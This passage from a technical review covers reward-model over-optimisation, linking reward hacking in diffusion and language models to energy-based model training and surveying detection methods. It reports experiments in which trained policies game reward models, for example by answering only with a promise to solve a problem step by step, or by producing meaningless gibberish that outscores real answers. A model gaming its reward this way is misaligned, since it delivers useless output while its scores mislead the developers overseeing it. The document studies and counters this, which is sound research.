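Their proof uses the fact that the expected reward is an average over the images the generator produces, so it can't exceed the reward of the single best image. It reaches that value only if the generator always produces the best image. Suppose two images for a prompt deserve scores of 9.0 and 8.9, and the reward model gives exactly those scores. Producing each half the time gives an average reward of 8.95, while always producing the first gives 9.0. Maximising even a perfect reward therefore removes all variety, although most people would be happy to see both images.

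The argument also explains why randomly disabling units in the scorer did not help. Averaged over the random choices, the result is another reward function with its own highest-scoring image.

With a KL penalty, the optimal generator instead follows the formula for π* given earlier, so the amount of variety lost depends on β as well as on the reward. If the two pictures were equally likely at first, the better one appears 73 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and more than 99.99 per cent of the time with β = 0.01.

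The proof concerns the optimal distribution for an unrestricted generator, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it. Still, Jena and colleagues observed severe collapse even when they trained only a small set of added weights, which limits the distributions the generator can represent.

A loss of variety alone does not show that the reward is faulty. If the generator keeps producing the same excellent picture, each image still has a high true value, so there has been no over-optimisation in the sense used here. A reward that scores one image at a time cannot express a preference for variety, so that preference has to come from a penalty or from a reward that scores sets of images.

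But the proof does not explain everything that Clark and colleagues saw. It predicts one image for each prompt, and with a good reward the best picture of a horse should differ from the best picture of a frog. The aesthetic scorer does not take the prompt as input, so its highest-scoring image is the same for every animal. Similar pictures across different prompts are therefore evidence of a deficiency in the reward, as are lower-quality pictures with higher scores.

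Yan and colleagues argue instead that the root cause of reward hacking in diffusion models is the way reinforcement learning assigns reward to denoising steps. Most such methods give every step the same final reward, although early steps work on an image that is mostly noise and late steps can only alter details. This mismatch may well make reward hacking worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because DRaFT's images also collapsed even though it does not assign a copied reward to each step.

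### Learning from scores alone

Policy-gradient training needs no gradient of the reward. The average reward of a policy π is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible outputs y. Changing the policy's weights changes π(y) but not r(y), and the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). The gradient of the average reward is therefore

Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The reward is used only as a number that sets how much to raise or lower the probability of each sampled output.

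Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 become the same numbers, so a trivial difference in score can affect training as much as a large one. Some of those trivial differences will come from errors in the reward model.

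Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model on AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered only with a sentence saying that it would solve them step by step.

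The gradient search had failed against the same Qwen model, probably because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution. The flawed steps remained and could still determine the minimum score. The policy could leave those steps out and write an announcement, which contains no wrong step, so a model that detects the first error has nothing to penalise. Resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no reachable spurious optima.

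The Skywork policy kept writing solutions but changed their style. On problems from another year, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When another language model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematical content, the reward fell to 0.472, so style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores of the larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so a test on ordinary text could easily have missed this weakness.

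### Optimised gibberish

Zhang and colleagues tested how far score-only training could go outside natural language. A language model wrote responses, and a fixed substitution replaced every token with another, which made the text meaningless. The reward model scored this text, and reinforcement learning updated the language model using only the score. The main target was a Llama-based, 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

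The team tried two kinds of substitution and repeated the experiment on a related reward model built on Qwen. The table compares the results for 100 test prompts with reference answers written by GPT-5. The percentages are the shares of individual responses that scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Above reference | Qwen-based model: average score | Above reference |
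|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Optimised, first substitution | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimised, second substitution | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Being off-distribution is not enough to earn a high reward, since random tokens are about as far from the training data as text can be and they score badly. The substituted text also scored badly before training. With the second substitution, it averaged −18.2 under the Llama-based model, lower than random tokens. The average then rose by 62 points while the substitution stayed fixed, so the whole increase came from the search.

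Drawing more random strings would not have found these texts. Among eight random strings for the same prompt, the best scored on average only 1.8 points more than the worst. If such scores are roughly normally distributed, the average GPT-5 answer scores more than 30 standard deviations above the average random string. Reinforcement learning can reach scores that high because each update changes what the policy samples next, so later samples build on the best of the earlier ones.

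The high scores depended on long stretches of text, so a developer who tested only short fragments of this gibberish would have missed them. For the first substitution, Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses for the Llama-based model at various lengths. At every length up to 1,792 tokens, the mean score was below the reference average. Extending the responses from 1,792 tokens to the full 2,048 raised the mean from about 7 to more than 30.

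These results do not measure what happens in ordinary training, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately moved the search outside natural language and switched off the KL penalty. Ordinary training starts with a policy that writes readable text, and a KL penalty can greatly reduce the net reward for gibberish. Suppose a policy always produced one string of 2,048 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy. The KL divergence would be about 18,900 nats. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 189 points, far more than the 26 points by which the best gibberish beat the reference answers. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would be 19 points, too few to cancel that advantage. Repetition would also reduce the penalty, because language models predict repeated text more easily.

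The one-sentence answer that the Qwen process reward model scored highly is much closer to ordinary text. If the reference policy produced it once in a million attempts, a policy that always gave that answer would have a KL divergence of only about 14 nats from the reference.

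## What energy-based training does that reward-model training leaves out

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked stayed fixed during the search, so the gibberish kept its high score however often the policy produced it. If the sampler of an EBM being trained by maximum likelihood had reached the same text, the next update would have raised the text's energy, which amounts to lowering its reward.

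Preference training does lower some scores. Suppose a labeller preferred response a to response b, and the reward model gave that choice a probability of P. With E = −r, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is

(1 − P) · (∇E(a) − ∇E(b))

Each update moves against this gradient, so it lowers the energy of a and raises the energy of b. The gradient is the same as the maximum-likelihood gradient for an EBM in which a and b are the only possible inputs. The partition function then has only two terms, so the training program can compute it without a sampler, but the loss includes no other responses.

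| | Energy-based model | Preference-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the data | Which inputs occur | Which of two responses a labeller preferred |
| Correction of the model's own high-scoring inputs | At every update, for inputs that the sampler reaches | None, unless developers collect labels for new outputs |
| Search procedure | Usually Langevin sampling, during training | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning or gradient ascent, after training |
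| Effect of limited data | Valleys that are too narrow, and minima that match no training example | Scores for unfamiliar responses that depend partly on chance |
| Location of spurious optima | Valleys that no chain entered, regions beyond the end of short chains, and gaps between training examples | Anywhere that the comparisons do not cover, from gibberish to fluent but empty answers |

The contrast in the table holds for maximum likelihood and contrastive divergence, which use negative samples. Some other ways of training an EBM do not use them, so, like reward-model training, they never search for the inputs to which the model assigns low energy.

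### Adding the missing step to a reward predictor

Engineers often have a fixed set of designs with measured values and want to find a better design without running new experiments. For example, they might look for a superconductor that works at the highest possible temperature, given measurements of 21,263 materials, each described by 86 numbers. They usually train a network f to predict the measurements, then follow its gradient to a design with a high predicted value. This method tends to produce a design whose value the network overestimates.

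Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, added a search for overrated designs to the training itself. At each update, the program takes designs from the data and moves each one 50 steps up the gradient of the current f. It then minimises

½ · (average of (f(x) − y)² over the data) + α · (average of f over the designs found − average of f over the data)

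where y is the measured value. The part multiplied by α lowers the predictions for the designs that the search found and raises the predictions for the real ones. The squared error keeps the predictions for real designs close to their measurements.

The straight line fitted earlier to the true reward x − x²/4 shows the effect. The data still lie between 0 and 1, and the step size is unchanged. The search moves every data point the same distance to the right, so the added term penalises the slope. The table shows where 50 steps from x = 1 end for different values of α.

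| α | Slope of the line | Final x | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 3.60 | −0.89 |
| 0.005 | 0.58 | 3.88 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

With α = 0.05, the optimiser stops almost exactly at the true peak, and the line's score there is too low. With α = 0.5, the line is nearly flat and the optimiser barely leaves the data. In all four cases the line ranks every pair in the data correctly, so a developer could not choose α using the comparisons a preference model trains on.

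Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the predictions for designs the search reaches are on average no higher than the true values. The proof assumes that the true value changes at a limited rate and uses a simplified theory of how networks learn. It covers only designs the training search can reach, so the final optimisation takes 50 steps, as the training search does. The same restriction applied to the short-run EBMs described earlier, which gave good images only if sampling stopped where the training chains had stopped.

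The team avoided tuning α separately for each problem by limiting how far the average prediction for the designs found could exceed the average for real designs, and letting the program adjust α to meet that limit. They used one limit for all four tasks with continuous designs and another for the three that involved protein or DNA sequences.

Across the seven tasks, the conservative method had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average of several predictors. The benefit came mainly from the continuous tasks. On the task of designing a four-legged robot, ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.293, while the best robot already in the data scored 0.565. On the sequence tasks, ordinary gradient ascent did about as well as the conservative method. These scores count only the best of 128 proposed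 designs, so it is hard to tell from them how many of the proposals were bad. For some tasks, including the superconductors, the "true" value also came from a learned model.

### The added term is contrastive divergence

Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, showed that the new term was already familiar from EBM training. Substituting E = −f turns it into

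α · (average of E over the data − average of E over the designs found)

Contrastive divergence minimises the same difference, starting its sampling chains at training examples. The designs found by gradient ascent serve as the negative samples.

The squared error also has a probabilistic meaning. Up to a constant, it is the negative logarithm of p(y|x), the probability of the measurement y if measurements are normally distributed around f(x) with a variance of 1. Minimising the full loss therefore fits a joint model of the form

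p(y|x) · p(x)^α

in which p(x) is proportional to exp(f(x)). At α = 0 the network only predicts rewards. When α is very large, it mostly models which designs occur in the data.

Unlike in standard EBM training, the search adds no noise, so it climbs towards the nearest peak instead of drawing samples in proportion to their probability. Nijkamp and colleagues found that noise-free chains starting from the data ruined an image EBM by flattening its energy until it was nearly constant. The slopes in the table shrink for the same reason, but here the squared error stops the flattening before the line loses all information about reward. This moderate flattening produces the caution.

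Beckham and Pal replaced gradient ascent with Langevin sampling, which adds noise. Their definition makes the resulting probability of a design proportional to the exponential of its predicted reward, although they describe it as proportional to the reward itself.

### A reward that peaks outside the data

Beckham and Pal tested the method on points in a plane. All the valid points lie on a spiral, and the reward is

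exp(−x₁²) + exp(−x₂²)

The reward reaches its maximum of 2 at the origin, which is not on the spiral. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, but both the text and the plot show the peak at the origin.) A good method should return points on the innermost part of the spiral, where valid points have the highest reward.

With α = 0, the slope of f led to the origin, so an optimiser would leave the spiral. With α = 50, it led back to the spiral, but largely regardless of reward. The original gradient search also kept returning the same few points. Langevin sampling restored the variety, but none of the tested values of α, which ranged from 0 to 50, gave samples that were both on the spiral and concentrated near the centre.

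Beckham and Pal attribute this to using one network, f, both to predict reward and to determine how probable each point is. Suppose a valid point on the inner part of the spiral has a reward of 1.5 and one on the outer part has a reward of 0.5. If f predicts both rewards correctly, the inner point is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the outer one, even if the two are equally common in the data. f must also be very low at the origin, which is invalid, to make it improbable, but the reward rises all the way towards it.

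Their solution was to train the two functions separately, an EBM p(x) for validity and a regression network f for reward, and then to sample from

p(x) · exp(w · f(x)) / Z

where w sets the importance of reward. At w = 5 and w = 10, the samples mostly stayed on the spiral and gathered near its centre.

Suppose p(x) is equal at the two valid points and lower by a factor of exp(20) at the origin. At w = 10, the logarithms of the unnormalised probabilities are 15 for the inner point, 5 for the outer point and 0 for the origin. The inner point is therefore about 22,000 times as probable as the outer one and 3.3 million times as probable as the origin. The reward network still gives the origin its highest score, but the origin's low density under the density model makes it improbable. Once w exceeds 40, the origin's extra half point of reward outweighs its low density, and it becomes the most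 probable of the three points.

The evidence for separation is plots from one two-dimensional problem, with no numerical scores and a single run at each w. Beckham and Pal did not repeat the experiment on the design tasks that Trabucco and colleagues used.

### The reference policy supplies the density

Language-model developers already use a separated model of this kind. Replacing p(x) with the reference policy and w with 1/β gives π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), the formula derived earlier for π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The reference policy therefore serves as the density model. Training it requires no negative samples because the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of one token leaves less for the others.

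*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The formula is the same wherever the reward comes from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also applies it to rewards from programs that check answers.

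A small calculation shows how much depends on β. Suppose a gibberish response has a reference probability of one in a million and a score of 40, while an ordinary answer has a reference probability close to 1 and a score of 17. These scores are similar to the ones that Zhang and colleagues measured. The odds of gibberish against the ordinary answer are

10⁻⁶ · exp((40 − 17)/β)

At β = 1, exp(23) is about 9.7 billion, so the optimal policy favours gibberish by about 9,700 to 1. At β = 2, exp(11.5) is about 99,000, and the policy favours the ordinary answer by about 10 to 1. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 1.66. The reward model is the same in both cases and still gives gibberish its highest score.

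The relevant probability is the total across all gibberish strings with the same high score. A thousand such strings, each with a probability of one in a billion, would have the same effect as a single string with a probability of one in a million.

This protection weakens when developers repeatedly replace the reference policy with the current policy during training, as they sometimes do. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of training with a reset after each have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the example, two rounds at β = 2 would turn odds of 10 to 1 against gibberish into odds of 9,700 to 1 in its favour. Real runs do not necessarily reach that optimum. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference gave much the same proxy reward as lowering β but a significantly higher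 true reward, which the authors attribute to the way training approaches the optimum.

Developers can also adjust the density term directly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes raising π_ref to a power α, separate from the weight on the reward. With α = 2, the gibberish counts as one in a trillion, and at β = 1 the ordinary answer wins by about 100 to 1. Unlike raising β, this does not weaken the effect of reward among answers that are equally probable under π_ref. But it also penalises unusual good answers more heavily. With α = 2, a good answer that is ten times rarer than another starts with a disadvantage of 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

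According to an identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any policy falls short of the best achievable objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy π*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore trains the policy to sample from a fixed energy-based model (EBM). Training the EBM itself would also involve changing its energy in response to the samples, which ordinary reward training does not do.

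Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution, π*, and failing to approximate it. If π* gives gibberish high probability, the target is wrong, but a weak optimiser may hide the problem by never finding the gibberish. A stronger optimiser would then approximate π* more closely and produce worse outputs.

### Lowering the reward model's own favourites

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing step to a language reward model. Its method, PET, starts with an ordinary preference-trained model. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses, picks the one that the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that response's score relative to those of a reference policy's responses. The preference loss stays in the objective, so the model is still trained to predict the labellers' choices. PET closely resembles the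 conservative method for designs, but it finds high-scoring outputs by best-of-64 sampling instead of gradient ascent.

The team trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and asked a larger language model to compare the summaries with human ones. When they optimised a policy against the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty, its summaries won 7.2 per cent of the comparisons. A policy optimised against the PET model, also without the penalty, won 40.8 per cent. Using the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty gave 40.2 per cent, so on this task the extra training replaced the penalty but did not clearly improve on it.

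Combining PET with a KL penalty was worse than using PET alone, with a win rate of 36.0 per cent. The penalty limited the policy's drift from the reference to 11.6 nats, whereas the best policy had drifted 114 nats. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty can exclude good policies merely because they are far from the reference.

The drift of 114 nats is also surprising because best-of-64 moves only about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples, so the final policy went much further than the search used to correct the reward model. Trabucco and colleagues had avoided this mismatch by keeping both searches to the same length. Lowering the scores of nearby high-scoring outputs evidently affected more distant ones as well, but one task is not enough to show that this usually happens.

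In another test, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that had labelled the training data also scored the continuations, so the team knew the gold reward. PET with no KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a penalty and 95.0 for DPO. Positive tone is a much simpler objective than general helpfulness, and the paper includes no tests of models larger than 1 billion parameters.

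### Training the energy and the policy together

A developer could go further and keep updating the reward while the policy is learning. Inverse reinforcement learning does this with demonstrations, such as recordings of a person walking. It learns a reward that explains the demonstrated behaviour while training a policy on that reward.

Yoon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Contrastive Divergence*, showed that training an EBM jointly with a learned sampler is a special case. Their objective is

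(average of E over the data) − (average of E over the samples) + τ · H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the sampler π, a measure of how varied its samples are, and τ is a positive weight. The sampler changes to maximise this quantity, so it seeks low energies while keeping its samples varied. The energy function changes to minimise it, which lowers the energy of the data and raises it wherever the sampler goes. Reading −E as the reward, the sampler as the policy and the data as demonstrations gives maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

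If the energy and the sampler can both represent the data distribution, training reaches equilibrium when the samples match the data and the reward is τ log p(x) plus a constant. A spurious optimum cannot persist at this equilibrium, because the sampler would move to it and the next energy update would raise its energy. Training a policy against a frozen reward model updates the sampler but leaves out the energy update that would remove the spurious optimum.

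The entropy term matters for the energy as well as for the samples. Yoon and colleagues tested the method on eight clusters of points in a plane. With τ = 0.05, real data points received lower energy than random ones 88 per cent of the time, close to the best possible rate of about 91 per cent. Without the entropy term (τ = 0), the rate was 51 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The samples collapsed towards a few places, so the updates had little information about the energy elsewhere.

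Updating the reward and the policy together can also make training unstable. In adversarial imitation, a related method for robots, a network learns to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's, and its output is the reward, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simulated walker that got worse partway through this kind of training.

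They instead learned the energy before training any policy. They added random noise of different sizes to recorded movements and trained a network whose slope pointed from each noisy movement back to the original. They then froze the energy and used it as the reward, starting with a heavily blurred form and moving to sharper ones as the policy improved. The resulting movements were comparable to those from adversarial imitation on several measures.

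This method never searches for the movements that the energy function scores best, so it lacks the correction that joint training provides. Its reward is reliable only within the range of the noise added to the recordings. Diwan and colleagues therefore need the largest noise to cover even the worst movements that the policy will produce.

### Typical inputs and better ones

All these methods of learning from demonstrations aim to reproduce the data. An EBM should give its lowest energies to the most common inputs, whereas developers use a reward model to find outputs better than the common ones. If an outstanding answer is 10,000 times rarer than a routine one, a perfect EBM must give it an energy 9.2 higher, even though a perfect reward model would score it above the routine answer.

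The most probable input can also be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every actual sequence has around 60. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model's most probable output is also often of poor quality. Even a perfect energy function can therefore give bad results when an optimiser minimises it instead of sampling from the distribution it defines.

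A developer therefore cannot simply copy the EBM's correction into reward training. EBM training can treat any excess of samples over data as an error because its purpose is to match the data. When the output a reward model scores highest lies outside the data, it may be an exploit or a real improvement, and the data are not enough to tell which. Lowering its score guards against exploits but also penalises real improvements, more heavily as α grows. Trabucco and colleagues warn that if α is too large, the optimiser cannot leave the data.

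New preference labels can distinguish exploits from good new answers. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Retraining lowers the scores of exploits but not of good new answers. Ordinary preference training omits this step, but the iterated procedure does correct the reward model's errors on its highest-scoring outputs, once per round instead of at every update.

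*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measured the benefit of retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers over four rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer to each. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but for most variants the gains became smaller after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth, whichever way the team combined the data, reward models and starting policies.

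## Detecting over-optimisation

The new preference labels that developers collect for iterated training can also reveal that over-optimisation has begun. Several cheaper checks use only quantities that the training program can compute without new labels, but none of those quantities measures true quality.

### Comparing proxy and gold scores

The direct method is to pause training at regular intervals, have the current policy answer prompts outside its training set, and score the answers with both the proxy and a gold scorer. The gold scorer may be a group of people, a larger reward model or a strong language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures the degree of over-optimisation by the gap between the two scores.

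A peak in the gold reward is the sign to look for. A widening gap between the proxy and gold rewards is a poor reason to stop, because selection on noise widens the gap even while the gold reward is still rising.

Two reward models also use different units, so their raw scores cannot be compared directly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* first standardises the scores, so that reward functions count as equal if they rank policies in the same order. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they match. The experiments repeated this every 300 training steps on answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

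Human labels make such monitoring expensive. Suppose people compare the policy's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and the policy's win rate falls from 60 to 57 per cent between two checkpoints. For the fall to be twice its standard error, the developers need about 2,200 comparisons at each checkpoint, or 43,000 for a run with 20 checkpoints.

Using a model as the gold scorer is much cheaper, but the model may share the proxy's errors. Suppose a policy's true quality has fallen by 1 point while the proxy's errors in its favour have grown by 4, so the proxy reward has risen by 3. The score from a gold scorer with none of those errors would fall by 1. If the gold scorer shared half of them, its score would rise by 1, and the developers would carry on training. Shared errors are likely when both scorers were built from the same pretrained network or trained on the same labellers'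 judgements.

An average can also hide a specific fault. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on visual rewards, describes runs in which the robot succeeded at the task more often but also made one kind of mistake more often. Developers who watched only for a drop in the success rate would have missed this. The researchers could measure both changes without relying on the reward because a simulator recorded what the robot did.

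### Warning signs that need no new labels

KL divergence from the reference policy is the easiest of these signals to compute and the most common. Wang and colleagues point out that it combines all changes in token probabilities into one number, whatever their direction. If a policy goes from agreeing with users' false claims 30 per cent of the time to 90 per cent, and otherwise stays the same, the KL divergence is only 0.8 nats. OpenAI's models typically drifted about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, so an alarm set at that level would miss the change.

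KL can also be high when a policy is not over-optimised. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice, once against a frozen reward model and once against one that they kept updating. The second policy drifted further from the reference, yet its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, was 34.5 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for the first.

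A stress test can help show whether reward is rising because of better content or just appearance. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, a method that alters the policy's outputs during training and scores them again. Some alterations change only the formatting and others damage the meaning. If adding headings to an answer raises its reward by 2 points and inserting a false statement lowers it by 0.1, the recent gains in reward probably come from appearance. Nobody has to label the altered answers, because the type of alteration determines which version should score higher. The test covers only the weaknesses its designers thought to include.

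Other methods examine the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model uses to represent each token. Huang and colleagues found that two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states, on average, than a preferred response and a rejected one. This difference grew in deeper layers. Responses with similar states also tended to have similar rewards.

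The R2M method passes the policy's last-layer states to the reward model and, at every training step, updates the small part of the reward model that uses them. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Reward model | With a Qwen policy | With a Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| With hidden states, before training | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| With hidden states, after training | 77.4% | 78.6% |

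The states evidently carry information about quality, but a reward model has to be trained to use it. Without that training, the states were about as useful to the Llama policy as random noise with the same mean and variance.

R2M is a method for correcting the reward model, and these results do not measure how often an alarm based on hidden states would be wrong. R2M also updates the reward model without new judgements, treating the highest-reward response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-reward response as rejected. If the top response is an exploit, the update raises its score further, whereas PET, the pessimistic method described earlier, would lower it.

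### Energy loss in the final layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, reduce the hidden states to a single number. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and a layer's energy loss as

ΔE = (energy of the layer's input) − (energy of its output)

averaged over the tokens of a response. If the input is (2, −3, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 2), the energies are 6 and 4 and the loss is 2. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the energy of an EBM. It measures the size of a network's internal activity and does not define a probability for the text.

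The final layer's energy loss rose gradually in all four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as they were trained on dialogue and summarisation. GPT-4 identified hacked responses using a list of typical symptoms, such as redundancy and excessive caution, and its judgements matched human ones more than 95 per cent of the time. Energy loss had risen more in the hacked responses than in the normal ones.

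When the team subtracted a penalty for changes in energy loss from the reward, the responses that GPT-4 classed as hacked largely disappeared. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama model's answers to those of ordinary PPO in 68 per cent of comparisons, and the PPO answers in 12 per cent. These results support a link between energy loss and hacking, although GPT-4 judged both the hacking and the quality.

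False alarms occur mainly because the loss also rises during ordinary training, including early on, when the policy is still improving. An alarm would therefore need a threshold, but the definition of the phenomenon refers only to an "excessive" increase.

The theory does not supply one. Miao and colleagues prove a bound on the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt:

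I(prompt; response) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + constant

Here σ is a positive constant, and α is the average energy of the layer's output minus that of its input. The average energy loss is therefore −α, so the bound depends on how much the loss varies between prompts, and raising the loss equally for every prompt would not change it. Miao and colleagues want to show that a higher loss lowers the bound, but they derive this only for losses below −α and leave the effect of larger losses open. Responses with an excessive loss are the most likely to exceed that threshold.

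The experimental evidence is better. In three of the models, responses with very high energy loss depended less on the preceding conversation, measured by how much harder they became to predict without it. The signal may therefore be good at detecting stock answers that ignore the question, but there is less reason to expect it to detect a relevant answer that is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues warn that training also puts optimisation pressure on any signal used as a penalty or stopping rule. A developer who penalises energy loss needs another check for reward hacking, because the policy may learn to keep the loss low while still hacking the reward. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also be a warning sign, and so can the norm of the training gradient, which some researchers treat as a sign of how accurate the reward is.

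### Flagging unfamiliar outputs

Many spurious optima lie far from the training data, so a developer might fit a density model to the data and flag outputs that it assigns high energy. This method is known to fail with some image models.

Li, Sommer and Chen (2019), in *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-Scale Denoising Score Matching*, trained an EBM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained it to undo added noise instead of using negative samples, a method Diwan and colleagues later applied to recorded movements. The EBM gave lower energy to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to its training data.

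The model had not overfitted to its CIFAR-10 training images, so overfitting did not cause the fault. Earlier studies had also found the fault in many density models other than EBMs. Li and colleagues also tried to identify unfamiliar images by how badly the network removed noise from them, with similar results. That measure seemed to depend more on an image's variance than on what the image showed.

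Even a perfect density model can behave like this. A CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 numbers. Suppose these are independent and normally distributed in the training data, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct energy is then half the sum of their squares, which averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of 39. Images with half the contrast have an average energy of 384, far below that of any training image. The model would almost never generate such an image, just as the biased coin almost never lands heads 100 times in a row, although that is its most probable sequence.

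In this example, a developer could catch the unfamiliar images by flagging unusually low energies as well as unusually high ones. This would still miss unfamiliar images whose energies matched those of the training data.

Over-optimisation is also difficult to detect in language models because a spurious optimum may be ordinary text, like the one-sentence answer that received a perfect score from Qwen-7B. A density model might well give such a sentence a high probability.

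More recent detectors look for outliers in a reward model's internal representation instead of in the raw output. Wang and colleagues describe one that uses a reward model trained with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the model retains about each response. Over-optimised responses then tend to fall outside the main cluster of representations. The Cluster Separation Index counts extreme outliers as an early warning, although a good new answer can also be an outlier. Miao and colleagues used the same representation to check their energy penalty, which greatly reduced the number of outliers.

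### What accuracy and benchmark rank predict

Before training, developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models have trained on them.

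Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent, but it chose correctly only 66.3 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a precise constraint, such as a ban on a certain letter.

Reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results. This is plausible, since both involve a similar choice among responses from ordinary language models. For PPO, the scores were helpful but less reliable. A reward model could produce significantly worse policies if its base model differed from the policy's, so the top-ranked reward model was not always the best choice.

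A reward model's benchmark rank can also mislead when the policy stays the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy. A high rank doesn't guarantee resistance to deliberate search either, since optimised gibberish could fool a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2.

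One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while optimisation also depends on their size. Doubling every reward leaves accuracy unchanged but changes the optimal policy exactly as halving β would. In the earlier example of curt and detailed answers, this change raised the share of detailed answers from 45 to 86 per cent.

One domain of RewardBench 2, called Ties, tests the size of score differences on questions with several correct answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" similarly and both well above any wrong answer. A reward model that scores "red" far above the other correct answers could have perfect accuracy and still train a policy to give no other answer.

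Reward-model accuracy has some value. The updates in R2M raised it by 5 to 6 points and also produced better policies, although other parts of the training also changed. Benchmark scores are probably more useful for shortlisting reward models than for choosing between the best of them. A developer can compare those by optimising briefly against each and examining the outputs.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

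Developers who find that a reward model favours long answers often correct its scores. A standard correction uses a fixed set of responses, the audit data, to estimate how much the score rises with length, and then subtracts that amount. The corrected score has no linear dependence on length in the audit data by construction, so checking for one there gives little evidence about what a policy will do.

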